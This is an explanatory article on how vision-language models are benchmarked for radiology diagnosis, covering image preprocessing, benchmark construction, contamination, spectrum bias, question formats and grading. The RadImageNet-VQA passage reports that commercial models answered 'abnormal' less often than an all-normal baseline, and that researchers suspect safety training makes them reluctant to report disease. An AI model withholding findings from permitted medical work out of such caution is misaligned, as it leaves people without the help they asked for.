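# Evaluating vision-language models on radiology diagnosis

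## What radiologists do and what the models are asked to do

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. GPT, Gemini and Claude are VLMs, and people now give them X-rays and other medical scans and ask what is wrong. Radiologists are the physicians who diagnose disease from these scans. Researchers compare VLMs with radiologists using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with known answers. For one deliberately hard benchmark, *Radiology's Last Exam* (RadLE), Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) gave 50 images to radiologists, trainees and five AI models and asked for one diagnosis per image, which is a small part of what a radiologist does with a scan.

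### From request to report

Suppose a 60-year-old smoker has coughed for two months. The family doctor requests a chest X-ray and writes on the request, "persistent cough, smoker, rule out a tumour." This note is the clinical question, and the radiologist will interpret the image with it in mind. The image, called a radiograph, is a flat picture of shadows. X-rays cross the whole chest and everything in their path overlaps in the image, so a rib or the heart can hide a small tumour. According to Physics World, the file then usually goes to the hospital's image archive (the picture archiving and communication system, or PACS) and on to the reporting software.

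The radiologist opens the image alongside the patient's earlier scans, known as priors, which often determine the diagnosis. A two-centimetre spot in the lung is probably a scar if it looked the same six years ago, but it is alarming if last year's radiograph was clear. The radiologist writes down the findings (what is visible, where, how large) and weighs a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could produce them. For the lung spot, these might include lung cancer, tuberculosis or a benign growth. The report ends with an impression, a short conclusion that answers the referring doctor's question and often recommends a next step.

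For this patient the next step is computed tomography (CT). A CT scanner measures X-rays from many angles, and a computer reconstructs the chest as a stack of cross-sections, or slices, often several hundred of them. Structures no longer overlap, but the radiologist has to find the few slices that matter. Every point in the stack has a value on the Hounsfield scale, where water is 0 and air is about −1,000. No screen can usefully display the whole range at once, so radiologists switch between "windows" for lung, soft tissue and bone, each of which spreads part of the scale over the available greys. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a magnetic field and radio waves instead of X-rays. It produces several stacks of images of the same body part, called sequences, which show different properties of the tissue.

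The radiologist also has to gather all this from different places. Imaging Technology News' *Transforming the Radiology Experience Through Integrated AI* (2026) lists separate applications for images, clinical information, AI tools and report dictation. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), who work for the radiology AI company Harrison.ai, write in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* that the company's current products identify a predefined set of findings very accurately, but that this helps with only one of the mental steps behind a report.

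RadLE's first version tests spot diagnosis, a narrower task than writing a report. The model has to name the single most specific diagnosis from one or a few images, without clinical history. Radiologists know this format from their board exams, and it is a fair test of whether someone recognises a disease. But it would leave out our smoker's cough, the smoking and last year's radiograph. For the 24 CT cases, somebody had already picked the slice, so the test doesn't include searching through the stack.

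### How a VLM processes an image

Before a VLM processes an image, software cuts it into small squares called patches. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who use Claude, gives the patch size as 28 by 28 pixels, so an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes 1,296 patches. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels for its recent models.

A neural network called a vision encoder then turns the patches into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. These numbers get their meaning from training. Google trained its medical encoder, MedSigLIP, to place images and text in a shared space, so that the vector for a scan lies close to the vector for a description that fits it. Mall and colleagues made this kind of training progressively harder by pairing images with wrong descriptions that read almost like the right one but differ in a clinically important way. Without such pairs, an encoder can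 succeed in training by relying on surface wording.

The vectors then go into a language model together with the words of the user's question. The model writes its answer one piece of text at a time, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. The answer depends on the image, the wording of the question, and what the model learned in training about which diseases are common and how reports usually sound. A fluent, plausible report is therefore weak evidence that the image influenced it much.

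A good deal can also get lost before the language model writes a word.

The first loss is resolution. Suppose the smoker's radiograph measures 3,000 by 3,000 pixels. The newest Claude models accept at most 4,784 patches per image, or about 1,930 pixels a side for a square image, and anything larger is scaled down. MedGemma 1.5, an open medical VLM from Google, works at 896 by 896, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), so each pixel replaces about eleven of the original ones. A hairline fracture may be only a few pixels wide in the original. For OpenAI's models, the resolution depends on the version and the setting. GPT-6 Astra takes the radiograph at full size by default, but at the setting called "high" the image is reduced to 1,600 by 1,600. For GPT-5, one of the models in the first RadLE, OpenAI's programming interface (API) reduces a large image until its shorter side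 is 768 pixels. Some of the difference between old and new scores may be due to these differences in resolution.

Greyscale is another problem, because MedGemma's encoder handles 256 levels of intensity per colour channel, while CT values span thousands of Hounsfield units. Google's engineers therefore put three different windows of CT values into the red, green and blue channels of one colour image. The red channel covers −1,024 to 1,024, so each level spans 8 units. The blue channel covers only 0 to 80, about a third of a unit per level, because grey and white matter in the brain differ by just a few units and would look nearly alike in the red channel.

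Claude and GPT accept ordinary picture formats such as JPEG and PNG, but hospitals store scans as DICOM files. Before a patient can show a scan to one of these chatbots, someone has to export slices from it as pictures. Whoever exports a slice chooses the window, and the model cannot change it afterwards. The models also don't receive the file's metadata, which in a DICOM file includes the physical size of a pixel. Without a scale bar in the picture, a VLM has no direct way to tell a 5 mm nodule from a 15 mm one.

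Dropping slices loses the most information. Google's engineers capped MedGemma 1.5 at 85 slices per query to keep memory use manageable, and sampled slices at equal distances when a study had more. A CT with 400 slices, each 1 mm thick, would keep about one in five, so a 3 mm nodule could fall entirely between two sampled slices. The cap applies to the whole study, so if an MRI has four sequences, the 85 slices must cover all four. Google Research calls the ability to interpret such volumes early and imperfect. General-purpose models nominally accept more images, up to 600 per request through Anthropic's API and 1,500 through OpenAI's, but the Claude chat app, which a patient is more likely to use, allows only 20 per message.

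### Three kinds of system

"AI in radiology" can mean very different products, and evidence about one kind says little about another.

Most of the AI products hospitals have bought so far are narrow detection tools. Each answers a fixed question, such as whether a head CT shows bleeding, and in the United States each needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for that use. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries on the agency's list of AI-enabled devices as of September 2026, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Nearly all were authorised as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, and few cite a randomised trial. The tools do not always save time. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz points out that radiologists have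 to track down every detection and work out which are real.

Companies train medical VLMs specifically on medical images and text. Palmer (2026) explains in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* that older tools highlight a spot for the radiologist to write up, while these models can process the entire image and draft many of the findings. Harrison.Rad 1.5 is typical. Its developers first trained a language model on radiology reports, then trained a vision encoder on about six million image-report pairs, and finally tuned the combined model on question-and-answer conversations about cases.

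In 2026 the FDA gave several report-drafting products "breakthrough device designation", which brings priority review but not permission to sell. One was Cognita's chest X-ray model, which Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*, describes as reportedly the first generative model in radiology to receive the designation. Harrison.ai received it in November for software that drafts reports from the current image, priors and clinical history. According to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), only 16% of breakthrough devices have won marketing authorisation. In August the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how it should assess generative AI devices. Some hospitals are already using their own tools. Physics World reports that a team at Northwestern Medicine in Illinois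 put AI-drafted X-ray reports into routine use and measured an average gain of 15.5% in documentation efficiency.

General-purpose models are VLMs built for all uses and available to anyone through a chatbot. People ask them to interpret scans, but no regulator has defined a radiological task for them, and their makers warn against this use. Anthropic writes that Claude is "not designed to interpret complex diagnostic scans such as CTs or MRIs", and OpenAI has a similar warning about CT. Three-quarters of the images in the first RadLE benchmark were CT or MRI.

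These groups overlap in the technology they use, so it is safer to sort products by the task they perform. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a detection tool, cleared in the ordinary way, that runs on a foundation model, a large, broadly trained network of the type that also underlies VLMs. Aidoc, another radiology company, built its report-drafting software on the same architecture as its cleared CT triage tool, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*.

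Training a model on medical data doesn't guarantee better results either. In Google's tests of classifying conditions in whole scans, MedGemma 1.5 scored higher than the general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash on MRI (64.7% against 60.3%) but lower on CT (61.1% against 62.9%). MedGemma is a small model, which makes its scores more impressive, but the test scans came from the same collections as its training scans, which should have given it an advantage.

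### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

The usual measures for a narrow tool apply to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows lung cancer. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. Prevalence is the share of the tested group who have the disease.

Someone who has just had a positive result wants a different number, namely the chance that the result is right. That is the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on prevalence:

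positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The negative predictive value is the share of people with a negative result who do not have the disease. Suppose 1,000 people take a test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged (true positives) | 450 | 9 |
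| Ill and missed (false negatives) | 50 | 1 |
| Healthy but flagged (false positives) | 50 | 99 |
| Healthy and cleared (true negatives) | 450 | 891 |
| Positive predictive value | 450 of 500 = 90% | 9 of 108 = 8% |
| Negative predictive value | 450 of 500 = 90% | 891 of 892 = 99.9% |

The tool is the same in both columns, but a positive result is nearly always right in the first and wrong eleven times out of twelve in the second. The second column is closer to ordinary life because most diseases are relatively uncommon and, as Knowable Magazine explains, a test given to many healthy people has more chances to raise false alarms. A developer who tests a tool on equal numbers of sick and healthy people and quotes the 90% is telling the truth, but that figure would badly mislead a screening clinic.

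Sensitivity and specificity are poorly suited to spot diagnosis. A reader choosing among hundreds of possible diseases has a separate pair of values for each disease, and 50 varied cases are far too few to estimate them. Datta and colleagues instead report accuracy, the average score across cases.

### Why testing became pressing

People already use AI for health questions, without waiting for the evidence. In a March 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, 32% of US adults said they had used AI for health information or advice in the past year (Tanatarova, 2026, *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*). That figure covers all health questions, so it does not show how many people uploaded scans. But patients do ask AI models to help interpret their imaging, and they now see nearly half of radiology reports before the doctor who ordered the scan does (Imaging Technology News,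 2026, *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First*). OpenAI has since given ChatGPT a dedicated space for medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*). Doctors use these models too. Datta and colleagues found widespread use of consumer chatbots for difficult cases, though they asked only ten trainees and practising radiologists.

Companies advertise expert-level performance, but Datta and colleagues object that such claims typically rest on public collections of chest X-rays, which are full of common diseases with obvious signs. Harrison.ai used a harder test, the British specialist exam for radiologists. On a simulation of one part of the exam, which 40 to 59% of human candidates pass at the first attempt, the company's earlier model scored 85.67% and every other model scored below 50%. Its successor was the only system to reach the pass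 mark in a later simulation of another part. Both results come from the company itself, and Harrison.Rad handles only plain radiographs and mammograms. On RadLE's mix of radiographs, CT and MRI, which was not used to test Harrison.Rad, the best general-purpose model scored 30%, compared with 83% for radiologists.

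## How clinical cases become test items

The radiologists' 83% and the best model's 30% are averages over 50 cases, and another 50 would have given different numbers. Such scores depend heavily on how patients' scans get into a test.

Suppose the CT of the smoker with the cough showed a lung cancer that surgeons then removed. Before anyone can use the scan as a test item, the hospital has to delete the details that identify the patient. DICOM metadata can include the patient's name and date of birth, and some scans also have the name in the image itself, so deleting the metadata isn't always enough. Wu, Wu and colleagues, in *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, deleted the metadata for their benchmark, RadM-Bench, and also redacted by hand. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) is building benchmarks from scans that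 many hospitals contribute, and in *Ways to get involved* it tells contributors to anonymise every case before they submit it.

Someone then has to choose what the test-taker will see. Half of RadM-Bench comes from a Chinese teaching hospital, and for these cases a radiologist picked the informative slices and the window that best showed the disease. Radiologists do the same when they prepare teaching slides, but these choices give away part of the answer. A test-taker who receives a CT in a narrow liver window can guess that the problem is in the liver. Wu and colleagues converted the complete scans into video, and all eight models that could take every frame scored lower on the video than on the hand-picked slices. They think this was mainly because the models failed to find the relevant slices, though the video compression also removed some detail.

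The item also needs a reference standard, meaning the answer treated as true and the evidence for it. This is easy for the smoker because a pathologist has examined the tumour under a microscope. Many patients never have a biopsy, so Wu and colleagues chose the evidence according to the disease. They used pathology wherever there was tissue. Senior radiologists confirmed conditions that imaging alone can establish, such as an aneurysm. For infections and inflammation, the team relied on the images, laboratory results or the discharge summary.

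All of these reference standards have weaknesses. Pathology results exist only for patients who had a biopsy or surgery, so a benchmark that required them would contain few of the small nodules that doctors only monitor. If the reference standard is the radiologists' opinion, a model that correctly identifies a finding they all missed is marked wrong.

### Hospital archives

The largest collections come from hospital archives. MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston, and CheXpert, from Stanford, each contain more than 200,000 chest radiographs. Peng (2025) notes in *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* that expert labels are scarce in this field. Radiologists could hardly reread that many images, so the builders used language-processing software to turn each existing report into a list of labels, such as "pneumothorax present". Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) object in *RSNA Large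 Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* that such labels include no information taken directly from the image.

An archive contains a hospital's own cases, so common findings such as fluid around the lungs dominate. Software extracts the labels from radiologists' reports. Radiologists write these reports to answer another doctor's question, so they may not list everything in the image. If a patient still has fluid around the lungs but the report says "no change since yesterday", the software finds nothing to extract. Such mismatches between label and image are called label noise.

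Wei and colleagues tested whether radiologists agree with labels taken from radiology reports. They had GPT-4o extract the abnormal findings from the reports of 13,735 chest X-ray studies, and a smaller model sort these findings under 12 headings. Seventeen chest radiologists then checked 1,000 of the studies, with three radiologists assigned to each study. They saw the images and the suggested labels but not the reports. In 619 of the 1,000 studies, at least two of the three did not fully agree with the labels.

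The 62% figure doesn't measure how many labels were wrong. Seven in ten of these studies had more than one label, and doubt about a single faint nodule was enough to count as disagreement because Wei and colleagues had to merge the answers "agree mostly" and "disagree". The radiologists also lacked the patient's history, which whoever wrote the report probably had. Some of the errors may have come from the two language models.

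The radiologists didn't always agree with each other. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning no more than expected by chance and 1 meaning complete agreement. Kappa was 0.81 for hiatal hernia, where part of the stomach slides up into the chest, but only 0.48 for airspace opacity, the hazy whiteness that pneumonia can cause. These figures are slightly inflated because Wei and colleagues compared each radiologist with a majority that included the radiologist's own vote.

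Noise of this kind limits how high a model can score by reading the images alone. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) studied models whose developers test them against labels from reports. Two radiologists read a balanced set of 200 cases for the study and scored 86% and 82%. A model that scored 97% on labels like these would probably have learned something about how the reports were written as well as about the images.

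Errors get worse when software then writes questions from the labels. *RadBench Dataset*, Harrison.ai's guide to its own benchmark, cites a question from a rival test about whether cardiomegaly is present "in the upper" part of a chest X-ray. Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart, so it has no upper or lower version. A question in another test is about the location of a brain tumour that doesn't take up contrast dye, but the scan provided was made without dye.

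For their own benchmark, REVEAL-CXR, Wei and colleagues kept only the 381 studies whose labels at least two radiologists had fully accepted. They took all 123 that showed a less common finding, then added the 77 with the most findings, for a total of 200. The mix of cases therefore no longer resembles that of the hospital archive the images came from.

### Teaching files, journals and exams

Radiologists also publish cases to teach each other, on sites such as Eurorad and Radiopaedia. The reference standard is the diagnosis that the site gives. Radiologists rarely write up ordinary cases, such as a routine pneumonia, so these collections are full of rare diseases and textbook examples.

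The other half of RadM-Bench consists of 360 Eurorad cases, which Wu and colleagues drew at random from 9,640, with 40 for each of nine subspecialties. Rare diseases make up 45.6% of these cases, compared with 8.6% of the 360 cases from the Chinese hospital. Wu and colleagues used an American catalogue of rare diseases for the Eurorad cases and a Chinese one for the hospital cases, so differing definitions may explain some of the gap, but hardly most of it.

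The mix of cases in the hospital half differs somewhat from routine practice too. It also has 40 cases for each subspecialty, so breast and heart scans are as frequent as chest scans. Only 3 of the 360 cases are plain radiographs, although chest X-rays are among the most common imaging studies in the world.

Researchers have also tested models on quiz cases from journals, such as "Diagnosis Please" in *Radiology*. Quiz cases need surprising answers, which again favours unusual diseases. Exam questions cover what examiners think a trainee should know, and the examiners write the answer key. *Performance Comparison of Cutting-Edge Large Language Models on the ACR In-Training Examination* (Young, Paloka and colleagues) used 106 publicly available questions from the American College of Radiology's exam for residents. The British specialist exam is not public, so Harrison.ai had to simulate it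 from other cases.

An exam's mix of cases can change from one year to the next. Until 2025, one part of the British exam asked candidates to report 30 radiographs quickly, and about half of them were normal. Its replacement contains only abnormal ones, so it can't expose a model that reports disease in every image. Such a model would have failed the old format.

### The 50 cases in RadLE

For the first version of RadLE, Datta and colleagues asked radiologists and residents at several institutions to contribute cases without identifying details. Two board-certified radiologists, each with more than five years of experience, reviewed all the submissions independently and selected 50: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 radiographs.

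A case had to be complex but realistic for daily practice or a board exam, and both reviewers had to have encountered it in the previous five years. It also had to have one unambiguous diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image provided, without laboratory results or a procedure such as a biopsy. The reviewers rejected cases with a broad differential diagnosis and cases that needed a second type of scan to diagnose. Datta and colleagues don't say whether pathology or follow-up confirmed the diagnoses.

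These rules somewhat favour the human readers. If two radiologists know a condition and agree that the image is enough to diagnose it, other radiologists have a good chance of diagnosing it too. No similar filter selected cases that models can solve, so part of the radiologists' 83% comes from the selection. But the cases were not easy, since trainees scored only 45%. It also seems fair to expect a diagnostic model to solve a case that can be diagnosed from the image alone.

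The rule against ambiguity matters more if the benchmark is meant to test uncertainty. Suppose 100 patients have lung nodules that look the same on CT, and 60 turn out to have cancer, 30 an old infection and 10 a benign growth. The best possible reader would say "cancer, 60% sure" every time and be right 60 times. RadLE's rules would exclude all these patients. On the cases it includes, a perfect reader would always be certain and correct, so any doubt reflects a lack of skill.

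RadLE can therefore show whether a model can identify cases beyond its ability, but not whether it can identify cases where the image doesn't contain the answer and the patient needs a biopsy. If a model expresses certainty whenever it identifies a pattern, its confidence might look reasonable on RadLE but be far too high for the 100 nodules. REVEAL-CXR has a similar gap because Wei and colleagues dropped the 619 studies that radiologists disagreed about most, even though they argue that studies with disagreement are especially valuable for testing models.

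### RSNA's CT benchmark

RSNA plans to keep cases in its first multi-hospital benchmark even when radiologists disagree on the diagnosis. The benchmark covers emergency CT scans of the abdomen. According to RSNA's *CT Abdomen Benchmark*, three board-certified radiologists will read each scan without seeing each other's answers, and a committee will decide the main diagnosis if they don't all agree. Every case will therefore have an answer, but a model probably shouldn't be fully confident about a scan on which three specialists disagreed.

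There are ten possible labels, including appendicitis, pancreatitis and "normal", and one scan can have several. Each hospital must supply at least four cases per label, two easy and two hard. RSNA's target ranges from 200 cases with 5 hospitals to 1,600 cases with 40.

RSNA promises in *Our Mission* that its datasets will be representative of real clinical populations. The CT benchmark should be representative of scanners and hospitals, but quotas make its mix of diseases less so. If every hospital supplied just the minimum, a tenth of the scans would be normal and half would be hard. In a real emergency department, some of these conditions are far more common than others, and many scans show nothing acute. RSNA intends to release the benchmark in 2027 and is planning others for chest radiographs and MRI of the nervous system.

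### Spectrum bias

A test score is distorted when the mix of cases in the test differs from the mix in practice, a problem called spectrum bias. A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Model A gets 90% of typical cases and 20% of hard ones right, while model B gets 80% of typical cases and 40% of hard ones right. Both are tested on two sets of 1,000 cases.

| | Routine test: 950 typical, 50 hard | Hard test: 100 typical, 900 hard |
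|---|---|---|
| Model A | 855 + 10 = 865 correct (86.5%) | 90 + 180 = 270 correct (27%) |
| Model B | 760 + 20 = 780 correct (78%) | 80 + 360 = 440 correct (44%) |

Model A's score falls from 86.5% to 27% although the model hasn't changed, and Model B now scores higher. A hospital that bought Model B for its score on the hard test would get more wrong diagnoses in ordinary use. Model B would therefore be the worse choice unless the 50 hard cases mattered much more than the other 950.

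Datta and colleagues call their benchmark "deliberately spectrum-biased". They wanted to find the models' limits, and they say the results may not carry over to routine work. Similarly, RSNA's *Benchmarking AI in Radiology* (2026), the outline of a course for radiologists, says that rare or exam-style cases can reveal how models fail, while large numbers of routine cases give a better estimate of clinical performance.

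Model rankings also change with the source of the cases. OpenAI's o3 led by a wide margin on RadM-Bench's teaching cases but finished just behind Gemini 2.0 Flash on the hospital cases. InternVL3-78B, an open model from Shanghai, did much better on the hospital cases than on the teaching cases.

On the teaching cases, all ten models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones when they had both the images and the history. Someone who writes up a rare disease for teaching usually picks a patient with the classic signs, which a model can match to a textbook description. On the hospital cases, only five of the ten models did better on rare diseases with images, and only three did with the history alone. The hospital comparison includes only 31 rare cases, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that a common disease with atypical signs can be harder to diagnose than a rare one with classic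 signs, and that you can't tell how difficult a benchmark is by counting its rare diseases.

### Contamination

Models may also have an advantage on the teaching cases because of contamination, the presence of test cases or their answers in a model's training data. Eurorad's cases have been publicly available online for years, some since 1999. A model trained on a case report might reproduce the diagnosis without using the image.

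All four commercial models that Wu and colleagues tested scored lower on the hospital cases, which had never been online. Contamination would explain this, but so would several other things, such as the hospital histories being in Chinese. Wu and colleagues therefore had the histories translated into English and ran all ten models again. Every model scored lower in English than in Chinese, nine of them significantly, probably because the translation lost information. So the Chinese language did not cause the lower scores. The hospital cases may still simply be messier, and Wu and colleagues did not test for memorisation directly.

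Young and colleagues tried to test directly whether the models had memorised questions from the residents' exam. They rewrote 63 of the image questions but kept the original images. Models that had memorised the questions should do worse on the new versions. Accuracy was 56.1% on the originals and 49.2% on the rewritten questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. They conclude that contamination may have played only a limited role.

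This is weak reassurance, because the scores did fall, by the equivalent of about four questions in 63, and a real effect of that size is easy to miss in a set this small. Keeping the same images is a bigger problem. A model that had memorised the diagnosis for a particular image could use it on both versions, so the experiment mainly tests for memorised wording. Replacing each image with one from another patient with the same disease would be more informative, provided the new image was equally difficult.

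Datta and colleagues used a reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture online, and found no duplicates in public datasets. This rules out the most obvious leaks, but the search would miss a case in a private collection that a company had licensed, or in a lecture that the search engine hadn't indexed.

### Publishing or withholding the cases

The surest protection is to keep the test private, as Datta and colleagues do with RadLE. Other researchers can ask to have a model tested, but the lab keeps the correct answers and its radiologists score the model's responses.

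Because the dataset is not public, outsiders can't check the diagnoses or regrade the answers. They also can't count the cases, which leaves the make-up of the test uncertain. Datta and colleagues list ten paediatric cases where they describe the dataset but six where they report the results, and the numbers for the other five body systems differ as well.

A private test also becomes a little less private each time researchers use it on a commercial model, because they have to send the images to the company that runs the model. Datta and colleagues switched off data sharing, used temporary chats where they could and deleted each conversation before the next case. They concede that the companies may still have kept some records.

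Wu and colleagues, by contrast, published their hospital cases so that others can test newer models. Anyone can now browse the cases in *RadM-Bench* on Hugging Face, a public repository for AI models and datasets. The cases were valuable partly because no model was likely to have seen them, but future models may well train on them.

Wei and colleagues released 100 of the REVEAL-CXR studies and kept the other 100 private for RSNA's own tests. Outsiders can inspect the quality of the public half, and a model that does much better on it than on the private half has probably seen it before. With only 100 studies in each half, however, a model that gets around half of them right would have to show a gap of about 14 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The CT benchmark will also be half public and half private, but developers may train on the public half, so a gap there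 would not be surprising.

A published test can also become harder to use when its source images disappear. Harrison.ai's public benchmark, RadBench, began with 89 X-ray cases and 497 questions written by doctors. The company instructs users to download the images themselves, 49 cases from Radiopaedia and 40 from MedPix, a free teaching atlas run by the US National Library of Medicine. The library has since shut MedPix down permanently because its priorities and resources changed. Mall and colleagues report that many of the images are now unobtainable and that only 69 usable cases remain in the part of RadBench with open-ended questions. They still publish scores for that part but warn against using them to rank models.

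## Question formats, prompts and the grading of answers

Even on the same cases, a model's score depends on the task researchers set and how they grade its answers. For example, a test could use the smoker's CT described earlier in at least five ways, and a model that had never been given a scan would score differently on each.

| Format | Question about the smoker's CT | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
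| Yes/no | Does this scan show lung cancer? | 50% |
| Multiple choice | Which of these four conditions does it show? | 25% |
| Single open diagnosis | What is the diagnosis? | Close to 0 |
| Ranked differential | What are the five likeliest diagnoses, in order? | Close to 0, but with five attempts |
| Full report | What are the findings? | No percentage, but an "all normal" report can serve as a baseline |

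The 50% baseline for yes/no questions assumes random answers. A model that always gives the same answer can score much higher or lower. *RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,000 CT and MRI images, 71.9% of them abnormal. When asked whether an image showed anything abnormal, GPT-5 was right 27.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 17.8%. Calling every image normal would have scored 28.1%. The researchers suspect that safety training makes commercial models reluctant to report abnormalities. The marking may also partly explain the low scores, because the software looked for the expected word and would have counted a refusal as wrong.

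Multiple-choice options also hint at the answer. The smoker's CT could show any of hundreds of conditions, and a list of four removes nearly all of them. If three of the four are liver diseases, a model can answer correctly just by recognising a lung. Butsanets and colleagues therefore took the wrong options from the same body region as the right one, and added "no pathology seen" to every question about disease. Models scored about 25% without the images, so the wording gave away little. Other tests give away more. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* reports that o3 scored 72% on questions from the Japanese radiology board exam with the images and 67% without them.

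### The same cases in different formats

Butsanets and colleagues asked about the same images in several formats, so differences in the cases can't explain differences in the scores. These are the results for naming or recognising a disease:

| Model | Open question | Four options | Four options, corrected for guessing | Yes/no, disease present | Yes/no, disease absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
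| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 41.2% | 21.6% | 54.9% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.1% | 44.4% | 25.9% | 50.2% | 30.1% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 11.7% | 47.1% | 29.5% | 86.7% | 33.7% |
| MedGemma 4B | 30.6% | 36.8% | 15.7% | 54.2% | 77.4% |

The corrected column assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random:

corrected score = (accuracy − 25%) / (100% − 25%)

For GPT-5, the correction removes most of the gap between multiple-choice and open questions. The gap stays large for InternVL, so it can probably pick many diseases from a list that it can't name unprompted. MedGemma did better on open questions than its corrected multiple-choice score suggests. Butsanets and colleagues found that medical models become less accurate when more questions include "no pathology seen" as an option, apparently because the models are biased towards diagnosing disease.

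The two yes/no columns have to be read together. InternVL scored 86.7% on diseases that were present, but it also answered "yes" for most of the diseases that were absent.

Large gaps between formats also occur outside radiology. In *ROUNDS* (2026), average accuracy on medical questions fell from 76.9% with answer options to 57.0% without them. One small model dropped from 79% to 25% on a set of skin cases.

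Answer options don't always make a case easier. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven AI products on 32 difficult cases, most of them orthopaedic. Six cases came in both a multiple-choice and a free-response form, which gives 42 pairs of verdicts. In 16 pairs the product passed only one form, and in 10 of those it was the free-response form. Several of the wrong options were mistakes that AI products had already made in free responses, which made them harder to rule out. The graders also failed a correct choice if the reasoning behind it was wrong.

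Sharma and colleagues conclude that the format effect is real. It's hard to be sure, because they asked each question only once in each format, and some verdicts would probably have changed if they had asked again in the same format. A single neck case also accounts for 6 of the 10 changes in favour of free response. Without that case, the products passed 7 of 35 multiple-choice attempts and 5 of 35 free-response ones.

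*MedGEN-Bench* (2025) gives an example of how answer options can hide errors that a model might make without them. Given a CT slice and eight options, the medical model HuatuoGPT-Vision correctly chose cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver. When it wrote a report on the same slice, it suggested Budd-Chiari syndrome, a blockage of the veins that drain the liver. This is only one case, and the two tasks differed in more than the options, but a patient would receive the report.

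### Slices, history and interface

Researchers also decide what information the model gets. Wu and colleagues ran the RadM-Bench cases with the clinical history alone and then with hand-picked slices added. On their scale of 0 to 3, adding the slices raised o3's score from 0.48 to 1.14 on the teaching cases, but only from 0.59 to 0.79 on the hospital cases, so o3 reached three-quarters of its hospital-case score with the history alone. RadLE's first version included no history, so scores on the two benchmarks measure different abilities. Wu and colleagues didn't test the images alone, so their results don't show how much a history helps a model that already has the scan.

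Models scored 5% to 31% lower on video of the whole scan than on the chosen slices. Six of the eight models that could take every frame did no better with all the frames than with a fifth of them.

A clinical history can also mislead a model. Sharma and colleagues deliberately wrote one that contradicted the image, and they list relying on a misleading history over the scan among the products' recurring failures.

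Researchers can test a model through a chat product or an API. Patients use chat products, but the company controls the settings and can change them without notice. An API gives researchers more control. On RadLE, GPT-5 scored 30% through the chat website and 25 to 26% through the API. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high improved the API score by only one percentage point and increased the average response time from about 10 to 66 seconds.

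The order was reversed for a later model. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, measured 51% through Google's web interface and 57% through the API. The web figure comes from a single run, and the three API runs ranged from 52% to 60%, so chance could explain much of the difference.

### The RadLE prompt

For the first version of RadLE, Datta and colleagues gave every model the same prompt. They told the model it was a board-certified diagnostic radiologist and asked for "the single most specific final diagnosis" in full words, on one line. They told it not to include descriptions, explanations or statements of uncertainty, and gave four sample answers, including "Pulmonary tuberculosis" and "Segond fracture" (a small break at the edge of the knee).

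Short answers are much easier to mark, but a radiologist who was unsure about the smoker's CT would write "probably cancer, biopsy recommended", which this prompt did not allow. A model that followed the prompt had to name a diagnosis, and a wrong guess was penalized no more than a blank. Readers therefore can't tell from the results whether a correct answer was a lucky guess or a confident diagnosis. For RadLE 2.0, the team asked for confidence ratings from 0 to 4 and accepted "I don't know", according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

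Asking for one diagnosis may also have lowered some scores. In one RadLE case, two pairs of foot bones had fused abnormally. GPT-5 identified both fusions in its reasoning but named only one in its answer, and Datta and colleagues think the request for a single diagnosis probably caused the omission.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of GPT-based differential diagnostic accuracy* lists prompts that range from one plain sentence to an introduction that tells the model it is a professor of radiology with 30 years of experience. In *DrVD-Bench*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked models for the type of scan, the body part, the organ, the lesion and the diagnosis. Models did best when they received all the questions in one prompt, and worse when the questions came one at a time and each prompt included their earlier answers. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the models lose track of the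 conversation. Another possible explanation is that the options for one question contain hints for the others.

### Partial credit

Datta and colleagues gave 1 point for an exact match with the reference diagnosis, 0.5 for a partially correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GPT-5 scored 30%, or 15 points out of 50. That could come from 15 exact answers, 30 partially correct ones or a mixture, so 30% isn't necessarily the share of cases that GPT-5 diagnosed correctly.

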